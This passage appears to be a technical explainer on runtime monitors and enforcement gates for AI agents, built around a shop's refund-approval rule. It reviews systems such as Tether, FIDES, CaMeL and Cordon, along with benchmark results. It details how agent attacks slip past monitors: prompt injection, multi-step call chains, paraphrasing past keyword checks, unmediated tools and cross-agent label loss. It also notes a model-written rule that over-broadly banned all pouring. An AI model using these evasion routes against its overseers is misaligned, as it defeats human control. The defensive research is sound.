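Suppose the shop accepts an approval from the clerk's supervisor, the supervisor's manager, or anyone further up. "Anyone further up" is hard to express in first-order temporal logic. For their evacuation rules, Kekatos and colleagues prove the closely related result that no single MFOTL formula can express whether a path exists between two points in a network of unlimited size. If the company has at most five levels of management, a developer can list the five cases, but has to revise the rule when the company adds a sixth level.

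Datalog, a logic programming language, allows a relation to refer to itself:

```
above(X, Z) :- manages(X, Z).
above(X, Z) :- manages(X, Y), above(Y, Z).
allow(O, A) :- approve(P, O, A), above(P, clerk).
```

The sign ":-" means "if". In the first two lines, X is above Z if X manages Z or manages somebody who is above Z. The third line allows a refund if anyone above the clerk approved it. The same technique can track private data through any number of intermediate files.

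FORGE, an enforcement system for agents, uses Datalog for this reason. *Securing AI agents*, by sasylabs, explains that evaluation is deterministic and that its running time grows only polynomially with the input. Developers can also analyse the rules before deployment, for example to find conflicts between them or to compare the behaviour of two versions. The shop could use that comparison whenever somebody edits the refund policy.

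Datalog is less suited to expressing that an approval is unused. In pure Datalog, new facts can add conclusions but never withdraw them, so a completed refund could not cancel an approval. Most practical versions add negation, which allows the condition "and no earlier refund used this approval". The developer also has to compare timestamps explicitly. The temporal formula is shorter for the refund rule, but Datalog becomes worthwhile once authority or data passes along chains of unknown length.

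### Splitting a clause between several monitors

Enforcing the shop's third invariant, that customer data never goes to an outside address, means checking both where a message is going and whether its text contains customer data, which a model could rephrase in countless ways. The framework from the evacuation study assigns such checks to separate monitors. It splits each policy clause into a spatial part (where people, vehicles or data may go), a temporal part (what must come first, and within what time) and a semantic part (what free text means).

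In the main example, an aircraft flying under a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. The agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the free-text field of the cargo list, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable on its own. To stop the crossing, the checker has to combine the history of the marking, the text of the cargo list and the aircraft's position. Position is a guard, a condition that determines whether the clause applies. If the spatial monitor reported a violation at every crossing, it would block lawful flights too.

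The framework has four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The two "presumable" verdicts mean that the answer came from a fallible test, such as a search for suspicious words. They differ from "undecided" because more events would not settle them. The combined verdict is the worst of the individual ones. An operator can choose to block presumable violations or refer them to a person. The framework has no liveness rules, so it cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

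Kekatos and colleagues tested their monitors on nine attacks and nine harmless runs. Seven attacks succeeded against only one kind of monitor, and three succeeded against the best pair. All three monitors together, when set to block presumable violations, stopped every attack and blocked none of the harmless runs. The researchers' AgentSpec-style checker, which looked at one call at a time, missed six attacks and blocked three harmless runs.

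The researchers designed these attacks against their own rules, and nine tests without a miss are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30%. A larger generated set of 400 runs per domain also produced no misses, but it varied the same families of attack. The weakest component is the semantic monitor, which searches for words on a fixed list, so an attacker can defeat it by paraphrasing. For the shop's emails, the split separates an exact check on the address from a check on the text that remains unreliable, and it shows which check produced a refusal.

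In a simulation with a scripted planner, the full framework cut violations from 77% of 400 missions to none. The share of missions that delivered patient records fell from 100% to 85%, because in the rest the planner could not reach any permitted destination.

The researchers also found three tools that could place a record in a forbidden location without triggering the spatial rule, for example by copying the record there instead of sending it. The refund rule has the same weakness if the agent can also issue store credit, since the formula mentions only refunds. A developer therefore has to list every tool that can produce the effect before choosing the event names in the rule.

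### How often models translate correctly

Whichever notation the team picks, someone has to translate the English invariant into it. A language model can do this in seconds, but Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning they described the intended problem.

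The two numbers are results for two models from a 2024 paper by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues. *Planetarium* tested translation from English into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL task has one file that defines the possible actions and another that lists the starting situation and the goal. The models received the first file and an English description, and had to write the second. The tasks came from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

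Many different files can describe the same task, so the researchers could not just compare the text. Their program converts each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any unstated goal facts that must be true, and checks whether the two graphs have the same structure. By this test, GPT-4o was right 24.8% of the time without extra training. The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the researchers trained on the task, reached 34.2%.

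GPT-4o's errors are dangerous because they can go unnoticed. A parser could read 96.1% of its files, and 94.4% of the files described a solvable problem. In roughly 70% of cases, then, planning software could have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem. The equivalent in monitoring is a rule that loads without errors and reports no violations because it checks the wrong thing.

The percentages carry over poorly to invariants. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Many of the mistakes came from the models adding object types that these versions of the toy worlds do not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types. Most of the descriptions involved dozens of facts, while the refund rule fits on three lines. A PDDL goal of this kind describes a final state, so the benchmark did not test "earlier", "since" or "unused".

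The benchmark was easier than the shop's task in one respect, because the models were given the vocabulary. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium assumes fixed domains, and introduces a test in which the model must also infer the predicates and the effects of actions. The shop must likewise define its own predicates, which includes deciding what counts as an approval and whether store credit is a refund.

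Studies of translation into temporal logic come closer to the shop's problem. According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, leading models write syntactically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often fail to capture the intended property. No study in the survey reports a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims. Some of the translation studies also do not involve agents, so these findings support general caution more than any particular error rate.

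The rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec give the most concrete picture of what goes wrong. Asked to protect system configuration files, the model covered the files in its examples and missed similar ones. It turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. With a recall of 70.96%, the household rules missed about 29% of the hazards. (The paper also gives 95.56% as the share of hazards stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall.)

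### Repairing a translation

The shop translates its approval rule into a formula once and then applies it thousands of times, so it is worth spending an afternoon checking the translation. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and others that break a long requirement into simpler parts. Both reduce errors but don't eliminate them. For the refund rule, useful questions to ask before writing the formula would be whether an approval expires and whether two refunds need two approvals.

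The developer can also test the formula on short traces. A supervisor who cannot read MFOTL can still judge whether the shop should allow an approval of $80 followed by a refund of $90, a refund followed by its approval, or one approval followed by two refunds. The developer then runs the monitor on the same traces and compares its verdicts with the supervisor's. The deployment rule mentioned earlier, which accepted approval after the event, would have failed a test like the second one.

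A program can help choose the traces. If a model produces two candidate formulas, the program can search small cases (two orders, two amounts, four events) for a trace that one formula accepts and the other rejects. For the versions with ONCE and with SINCE, it would soon find the trace with two refunds. The supervisor's answer rules out one candidate, and the shop can keep the trace as a permanent test. The method fails if both candidates contain the same mistake, because the program then finds no trace on which they disagree.

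MonPoly agreed with the researchers' own monitor on all six violations. This is good evidence that both evaluated the rules correctly, but running a second monitor on the same formula can't show whether the formula matches the policy.

The tests should include harmless traces as well as attacks. In the evacuation study, the rule for opening a data channel looked up the permission under the name of the destination's security domain, while the rule for sending a record directly used the name of the partner organisation. The hand-written attack involved no permission, so both lookups correctly failed and the attack did not reveal the mismatch. When the researchers generated 33 legitimate variants in which the agent had permission, the monitor refused them all.

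## Recording enough of the agent's behaviour to judge it

The formula for the approval rule mentions approvals and refunds. If either kind of event fails to reach the monitor, or arrives without its order number, the verdicts will be wrong no matter how carefully the shop wrote the formula. So the shop also has to decide where in its software to record events and which details to keep.

### Four places to capture events

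A developer can capture events in the agent framework (the library that runs the model's loop), at a gateway that tool calls pass through, in the operating system, or at the boundary with another agent that does part of the work. Ferrando's AgenticRV has adapters for three of these. One works inside the LangGraph framework. Another wraps the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and the third wraps Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating tasks between agents.

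| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Can it hold an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Workflow steps with their inputs and outputs, local tool calls, most model calls | Model calls that bypass the framework's components, some changes to internal state | Only at certain points, such as tools the developer has wrapped |
| Tool gateway | The tool's name, arguments and result | Calls that go around the gateway, and whatever the tool does internally | Yes, if the developer sets it to intercept and not just observe |
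| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | The purpose of an action, and the content of encrypted traffic unless something decrypts it | Yes, if commands run in a sandbox |
| Remote agent | Messages sent, status updates and results returned | Everything the remote agent does internally | Only the outgoing request |

The $120 refund on order 4417 is easiest to see at the gateway, because the order and the amount are arguments of the call. The operating system would show an encrypted connection to the payment service. If the shop delegated refunds to a payment company's agent, the shop might receive only a message that the task was complete, which would come too late to stop the refund.

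The supervisor's approval may never pass through the gateway, though, if it happens in a different part of the software. The shop then needs events from both places and a way to match them.

### Working out what a command did

A gateway is a poor place to monitor an agent that runs shell commands, because a command that starts a script may read twenty files and open a network connection without its text showing either. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that instead monitors what the command does to the computer.

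In one example, a company lets its agent read an inventory file but not send it to an outside site. The agent uploads a harmless status report to that site, overwrites the report with the inventory, and then runs the upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and refuse the second, even though the commands are identical.

Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files. Outgoing web requests wait at a local proxy.
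2. It records the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network.
3. It translates these into 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If a process has read one file and then writes to another, Tether records a copy.
4. It checks each action against the policy, using a sensitivity label on every file and another on the agent's working memory. A copy takes the label of its source, so the report becomes sensitive once the inventory overwrites it.
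5. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The translation in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. When a program reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes that data from the first went into the second, because you can't always tell from the system calls whether it did. A command that searches every file on the machine therefore counts as reading the secret ones, even if it prints nothing from them.

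The policy and the monitor are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of their 24-rule policy, for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never leaves the local machine. Another is that an agent which has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. They also proved general facts about the policy language, for example that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, and that a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. (They had a language model look for the proofs of the invariants. This does no harm, because Lean accepts only proofs that are correct.)

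All of these proofs start from the abstract actions, so if the tracing step misses a copy, the monitor applies its rules correctly to a history that did not happen. The researchers could test that step but not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations whose correct translation they knew, ran them through many different operating-system mechanisms, and compared the monitor's decisions and labels with the expected ones. They also told an agent to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps such as untracked hard links (second names for the same file). Like other clean test results, the final 0% puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for similar attempts.

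On recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks but also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Fifty of these false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files, which an operator might well want to know about. Another 17 came from broad file searches.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could follow every action. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can refuse but not interpret. In a further 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other, someone would have to judge content, such as whether an edit to a permitted code file is malicious. The researchers also refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces, so the results do not show how it would perform on new attacks.

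The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, the checker in Claude Code that uses a language model to review commands. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it their policy in writing, it caught 89.2% and blocked 3.5%. The comparison somewhat favours Tether because it leaves out the runs that only a checker that judges content could handle.

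Tether would add little to a refund agent that can only call three tools, because the approvals are stored in a database and the prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for simulated services. But if the agent could also run commands on a machine that stores a payment password, a label on the password file would let a monitor stop the agent from accessing the password.

### When two histories look the same

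AgenticRV gives each monitor its own view of the events. A "projection" selects the fields that the monitor receives, and an "abstraction" converts them into the monitor's input format. This protects private data, since a monitor that checks the order of events doesn't need the text of a report. But a discarded field may be needed to reach the correct verdict.

Ferrando states exactly when a view is sufficient. For every pair of histories that can occur in the deployment:

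```
if view(history 1) = view(history 2)
then answer(history 1) = answer(history 2)
```

Here "answer" means the verdict that the rule itself requires. Suppose the shop's adapter drops order numbers. In one history, a supervisor approves a $120 refund on order 4417 and the agent issues it. In another, the approval is the same, but the agent refunds $120 on order 5208. The monitor receives "approve $120, refund $120" both times, so it must return the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of the histories.

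Conversely, if histories that look the same always have the same answer, a correct monitor exists in principle. For each view, it returns the answer that all the matching histories share. The proof shows only that such a monitor exists, so a developer still has to write it. Nian and colleagues' result about missing log fields applies the same idea to audits.

How much detail a monitor needs depends on which histories can occur. If every conversation concerned a single order and had its own monitor, the shop could drop the order number without losing information the monitor needs.

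Dropping whole events can also change a verdict. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six events. If a developer filters out routine diagnostic events to save work, an older approval may fall within the last six and count as recent. The 24-hour limit in the shop's rule avoids this problem, but only if every event has a timestamp.

Ferrando tested the effect of missing information in two small experiments with an incident-response agent whose actions were chosen by a script, without a language model. In the first experiment, a temporal monitor checked that a repair had a recent approval and a recent checkpoint, and a separate monitor checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. In the second, approvals happened in LangGraph while reports went out through MCP, and each report needed an approval for its own incident.

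| Experiment | What was active | Unsafe requests let through | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two monitors | Neither | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Two monitors | Temporal monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Two monitors | Report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Two monitors | Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Two capture points | All events, with the incident's identity | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Two capture points | All events, without the incident's identity | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
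| Two capture points | MCP events only | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

The temporal monitor received only a yes-or-no field for whether a report contained a secret, not the report's destination or text. It therefore missed a report sent to a forbidden address and another whose field was wrong. The report monitor had no record of earlier events, so it did not detect that one approval was missing and another was outdated.

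In the second experiment, removing the incident's identity let an approval for one incident release a report about another. Removing the approval events made the monitor block both legitimate reports, because it found no approvals. An operator would notice the blocked reports quickly because somebody would complain, but the mistaken release might go unnoticed for months.

Ferrando wrote the action sequences specifically to expose these weaknesses, so the counts illustrate how the failures arise but do not measure how often they would occur in practice.

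### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues asked whether existing benchmarks record enough to check rules that depend on past events. In their replay study, they converted recorded runs into events and fed these to MonPoly, without running any agent.

Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read. Its tasks simulate banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. The second source, STAC, has 483 recorded attacks, each a sequence of calls that look harmless individually but cause harm in the last step.

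Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

- destroying or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending information out
- operating a device or changing a configuration

A program assigned tools to these types by looking for keywords such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

| Data | Runs | Runs on which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
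| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. Firing at the call would still be early enough if the system held the call before it ran.

The AgentDojo figures in the table come from runs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo's archive, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. A newer agent would probably choose different calls, so the shop should not expect to see either headline rate.

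The more important weakness is that the records contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs has one, and only six of the STAC attacks do. Without a recorded approval, the rule "moving money requires an earlier approval" fires on every payment. The temporal part of the formula therefore has no effect, and the researchers admit that a keyword filter would reach the same verdicts. This is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because paying bills is a normal part of a banking agent's job.

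By Ferrando's condition, a better formula could not have fixed this, because an approved payment and an unapproved one leave the same record. Both collections also lack timestamps, so the researchers could test rules with time limits only on logs they wrote themselves.

The keyword matching also introduced errors. An early version treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Because "slack" contains "ack", inviting a user to Slack counted as permission for everything that followed. Fixing this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. On STAC, four monitors agreed on all 347 detections, but they all read the same converted events, so their agreement doesn't show that the conversion was correct.

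### How many alarms would be correct

Detection of 70.1% with a benign firing rate of 29.3% may sound like a usable, if rough, alarm. Its value depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is a successful attack and the shop's agent handles 10,000 runs a day. The rules would catch 7 of the 10 attacks. They would also fire on 29.3% of the 9,990 harmless runs, which is 2,927 false alarms. The share of correct alarms is:

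```
      0.001 × 0.701
---------------------------------  =  0.0024
0.001 × 0.701  +  0.999 × 0.293
```

About 0.24% of the alarms would be correct, or one in roughly 420. With only 123 harmless runs in the sample, the true firing rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 22.0% to 37.8%, but this moves the answer only between about 0.32% and 0.19%. For half the alarms to be correct, the rules could fire on no more than 0.07% of harmless runs. (STAC contains only attacks, so nobody can do the same calculation for it.)

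Tether's figures are much better, but it has the same problem. If it catches every attack and blocks 4.7% of harmless runs, about 2.1% of its blocks would be correct. Sistla and colleagues themselves warn that most blocks in real use will stop harmless actions.

The calculation treats an alarm as a sign of an attack, but the shop's approval rule is meant to catch any refund without an approval, whether the cause is fraud or a model's error. If the monitor receives every approval, an alarm for a missing one is correct in both cases. Honest refunds would seldom set it off, because they have approvals. For rules of this kind, the shop would therefore gain more from complete records than from more sensitive detection.

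### Where a value came from

Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which a banking agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run the payee is a supplier from the transaction history, while in the other the account number appears only in the text of an email. To tell the runs apart, a monitor needs provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from.

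The researchers replaced the general rule about moving money with one that fires only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the GPT-4o banking runs, this cut false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless runs (44.0%) to 6 (24.0%), but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The evidence for fewer false alarms is firmer across harmless runs from all the models, where the new rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 runs and added none. New payees are common in honest banking too, so the new rule still raises false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from about 0.18% to 0.29%.

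Text that an attacker could have written can't establish that a payee is known, so the researchers accept a payee as known only if a lookup that the agent actually made returned the account number. In their tests, this stopped every evasion they had found without changing detection or the benign firing rate. It would not help if the attacker controlled the service that answers the lookup.

The original provenance rule and the repaired one give identical results on records without an attacker, so a developer who tests only on ordinary traffic can't tell which one is in use.

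The study proposes three further conditions: a trusted contact must date from before the current session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must have explicit confirmation. The recorded runs lack the fields needed to test these conditions.

### Labels that travel with the data

The payee rule traces a single value back to its source, whereas information-flow control labels every value, including those the agent derives from others. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

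Labels suit the shop's rule on customer data. The system labels whatever the model writes after seeing a customer's details, so the label remains even if the model rephrases them, whereas a word search could miss them. The monitor then checks whether the email's recipient is a permitted reader, without interpreting the text.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft on this principle. Before each tool call, a policy can require that only trusted data influenced the choice of action and that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

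If these checks were applied simply, a model that had read one outside email could no longer send anything, because everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES puts untrusted results into named variables. When asked to forward three emails to a colleague, for example, the model sees only the variable's name and passes that to the messaging tool, so the emails' text cannot influence which tool it calls. If the task requires a summary, a second model without any tools reads the variable and puts its answer into another variable. FIDES can also limit the second model's answer to yes or no, so that hostile text affects at most one bit, which a policy may allow.

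The guarantee covers the direct movement of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the hidden content.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Every design in the comparison let attacks through when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The larger gain with o1, the stronger model, suggests that handling variables depends on the model's ability to plan. Both models are now old.

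CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes the whole plan in advance as a short Python program. A quarantined model without tools handles the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, keeps a list of sources and permitted readers for every value. Policies written as Python functions read these lists and allow or deny each tool call. Hostile text may determine which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, but it can't add steps to the plan.

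That protection does little if the plan contains every possible step. In one of *The LLMbda Calculus*'s (2026) own reruns of CaMeL, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a loop with an option for each tool, which let whoever had written the file choose the tools. The paper also tested CaMeL on the model MiMo-v2.5 without its policy checks, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Every attack failed once the checks were on, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

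Cases where the user requests the same action that an attacker wants remain difficult for all such designs. For example, a user might tell the agent to make whatever payment is specified in a document that an attacker wrote. *The LLMbda Calculus* found the same small set of remaining failures in four independent systems and regards it as a general limit of information-flow defences.

Labels can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinator put text from a database into its instructions to the messaging agent. The coordinator had treated that text as untrusted, but the messaging agent treats its instructions as a user's request. Its privileged model therefore read the text and changed its plan, even though each agent had behaved correctly according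 to its own records.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is low mainly because few attacks in the benchmark exploit the handover between agents, and an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it. The researchers ran these tests without any data policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change an agent's plan. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

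### Twelve fields for each event

From the gaps in the recorded runs, Kekatos and colleagues derived a list of 12 fields that each event should have. For the shop's $120 refund, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the shop can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 9 March, 14:05 | Whether the approval is under 24 hours old |
| actor | Refund agent | Whether the agent approved its own request |
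| tool | Payment service | Whether the call went to the right service |
| action | Refund of $120 | Which rules apply |
| object | Order 4417 | Whether the approval is for this order |
| recipient | Card ending 2206 | Whether the money returns to the buyer |
| source | Lookup in the order database | Where the card number came from |
| approval_id | A-318 | Whether an earlier refund used this approval |
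| session_id | Conversation 52 | Whether evidence comes from this conversation or an earlier one |
| state_before | $310 refunded today | Whether the refund would exceed the daily cap |
| state_after | $430 refunded today | Whether the payment took effect |
| trust_domain | Shop's internal systems | Whether an outsider could have written the evidence |

The list has no separate field for an amount, although the researchers want each approval to include one. The shop would have to add that field or record the amount as part of the action, as above. The number in the approval_id field distinguishes two otherwise identical approvals on one order.

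Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action and, in some runs, the object and the recipient. They don't record timestamps, approval numbers, session numbers, the state before and after, or the trust domain. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the surrounding software already has all 12 values when the call is made, so saving them adds little overhead.

An approval field stays empty, however, if nobody has the chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody could have approved its actions. Tau-bench's customer-service rules, by contrast, tell the agent to ask the user before it changes anything. The user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of tau-bench's 1,980 recorded runs, compared with 0.6% of STAC's attacks. But that permission comes from the customer, and the shop needs approval from a supervisor.

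## Stopping a violation before it takes effect

Once the monitor receives an approval with its order number, amount and time, it can distinguish a permitted refund from a forbidden one. This protects the shop's money only if the software holds each payment until the monitor returns a verdict, then blocks the forbidden ones.

### What a reference monitor needs

The idea of a reference monitor goes back to a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the three classic requirements: every action must pass through the monitor (complete mediation), the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to reason about.

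The second requirement covers the monitor's data as well as its code. An agent with general access to the database could reset the day's refund total to zero, and the monitor would then allow another $500 even though its code was intact. The third requirement is a reason not to use a language model as the judge, because nobody can work out from its parameters what it will permit.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce by halting

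Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can achieve if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can only stop the program before its next step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce nothing except safety properties, the rules that a finite beginning of a run can already break for certain. The proof rests on three observations:

1. The monitor sees one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
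2. The monitor can't wait for a later step to put things right, because the program might stop first. If the rule rejects the beginning of a run, it must therefore reject every continuation too.
3. The monitor has to act at some definite step, so every forbidden run must go wrong after finitely many steps.

Information flow cannot be judged from a single run. An email reveals a customer's address if a different address would have led to a different email, so detecting a leak requires comparing the actual run with runs that never happened. Schneider notes that monitors built for this purpose enforce a stricter rule, which prevents leaks but also forbids some harmless runs. The data labels in FIDES do this because a summary keeps its label even if it contains no customer details.

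A monitor that can only halt an agent also can't make it keep a promise. In one of Schneider's examples, a rule forbids a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can also comply by shutting down without delivering. Similarly, halting an agent can prevent an unapproved refund but can't make the agent pay an approved one.

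Some safety properties are out of reach too, including the five-day deadline for refunds. A monitor with a clock can detect a missed deadline, but stopping the agent does not pay the customer. As Schneider puts it, a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time. (If the limit counted the program's own steps, halting would work.)

Several halting monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules, provided that any one of them can block an action.

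*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce everything a halting monitor can, and more. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) calls monitors that do both "edit automata". According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), edit automata can also enforce some liveness properties. The refund gate works by suppression, refusing one call while the conversation continues.

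*Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) gives a small example of insertion. An app must release the media player before it stops. If the app tries to stop without releasing it, the automaton releases the player and then lets the app stop.

Insertion would help the shop keep its five-day promise, because the monitor could pay any approved refund still outstanding on day four. The payment service would still have to be up that day. The monitor would also move money itself, so a mistake in it could send a wrong payment instead of causing a wrong refusal.

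### Why a gate is enough under four conditions

Ferrando gives a short proof that blocking works. It applies to safety properties and needs four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. Checks and effects take turns, so the gate always judges an action against what has really happened.
3. The gate rejects every action that would make the history break the rule.
4. If the gate rejects an action, or the check fails, the software does not release the action.

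The proof is by induction on the completed effects. The history starts empty, so it complies with the rule. Suppose the history complies and the agent requests another action. If the gate blocks the action, the history does not change. If the gate releases it, conditions 3 and 4 guarantee that the history still complies once the action is added. The history therefore complies after every step.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, which could be confused, hijacked or hostile. All the assumptions concern the software around it, and each can fail:

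| Condition | How it might fail | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect passes the gate | A developer adds a store-credit tool and connects it directly | Money leaves without a check |
| Checks and effects take turns | Two refunds arrive together | Both checks read the same total |
| The gate rejects every bad action | The adapter drops the order number | An approval for order 4417 releases a refund on order 5208 |
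| A rejection stops the release | The monitor only observes, or its verdict arrives late | The log shows a violation beside a completed payment |

The first condition is probably the hardest to maintain, since any new tool or leaked password can break it. The proof covers a gate that replaces bad calls only if the gate also checks the replacements.

### Attempts and effects

The formula for the approval rule begins with ALWAYS, so if the monitor reads every request, including the blocked ones, the first unapproved request makes the formula false for the rest of the run. Blocking the payment doesn't change that, because the agent did make the request. If the shop's policy blocks requests whenever the verdict is "violated", the monitor will block every later request. At 11:05 it blocks the second $80 refund on order 17. At 11:20 it also blocks a $60 refund on order 18 that a supervisor has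 just approved.

Ferrando classes this as fail-stop behaviour. An organisation may want one forbidden attempt to stop the agent until a person has reviewed the case. If so, it should end the task openly rather than refuse each later request, because repeated refusals suggest that those requests are also forbidden, when they may be allowed.

An agent that should keep working after a blocked request needs what Ferrando calls a recoverable gate, which checks only whether the current request is permitted, given the approvals and the payments that actually went out. To build one, the developer drops ALWAYS from the formula and evaluates the rest whenever a refund is pending, counting only completed refunds as earlier ones. The $60 refund then passes. A second monitor that cannot block requests can still check the ALWAYS version and record the attempted violation. In Ferrando's tests, a gate of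 this kind refused a report containing a secret and afterwards let a public report through.

Resetting the monitor after each block erases history that later decisions need. If a reset cleared the day's total, a fraudster could deliberately trigger a refusal and then try to get another $500.

### What the software can do, and when

Blocking is only one possible response. Which others are available depends mostly on how far the action has got:

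| Response | When it is possible | Example in the shop | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | While the gate holds the call | Refuse a second $120 refund | A mistaken block leaves a customer unpaid |
| Revise | While the gate holds the call | Cut a $130 refund to the approved $120 | The gate has to check the new call as well |
| Ask a person | While the gate holds the call | Refer the refund to a supervisor | The facts may change before the answer comes |
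| Pause | Between actions, or while the gate holds a call | Stop all refunds during a suspected fraud | Harmless work waits too |
| Abort | At any point in the run | End the conversation | Completed payments stand |
| Roll back | After a change to data the shop controls | Restore the order's old status | It does not reach outside parties |
| Compensate | After an outside effect | Ask the customer to return $120 | The customer may refuse |

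AgenticRV's gates currently support four reactions: allow, log, block and replace. AgentSpec can have the model examine its own plan, which is a form of revision.

The order of steps in a task determines how much the shop can still undo when something goes wrong. *Semantic transactions*, a blog post on agent workflows, explains the "saga", a pattern from distributed systems. The early steps each have a compensating action. The next step is the "pivot", which nobody can undo. The software must be able to repeat every step after the pivot until it succeeds.

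For a refund, the shop could first mark the parcel as returned and reserve the money, since it can reverse both steps. It would then make the payment, which is the pivot, and send the confirmation email last. If the agent sent the email first and the payment then failed, the customer would already have been promised the refund, and no rollback could undo that.

### Holding everything back until the task is finished

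A gate that decides on each call as it arrives may allow an early action before the evidence against the task is complete. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each call is reasonable on its own, but the summary in the message may leak the key.

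The Cordon system treats the whole task as one transaction, like those in a database. While the agent works, Cordon writes file changes to a private copy and holds outgoing messages in an "outbox". It also records which earlier results each result came from. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the changes, the pending messages and the chain of results together. If they comply, it makes the file changes permanent and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

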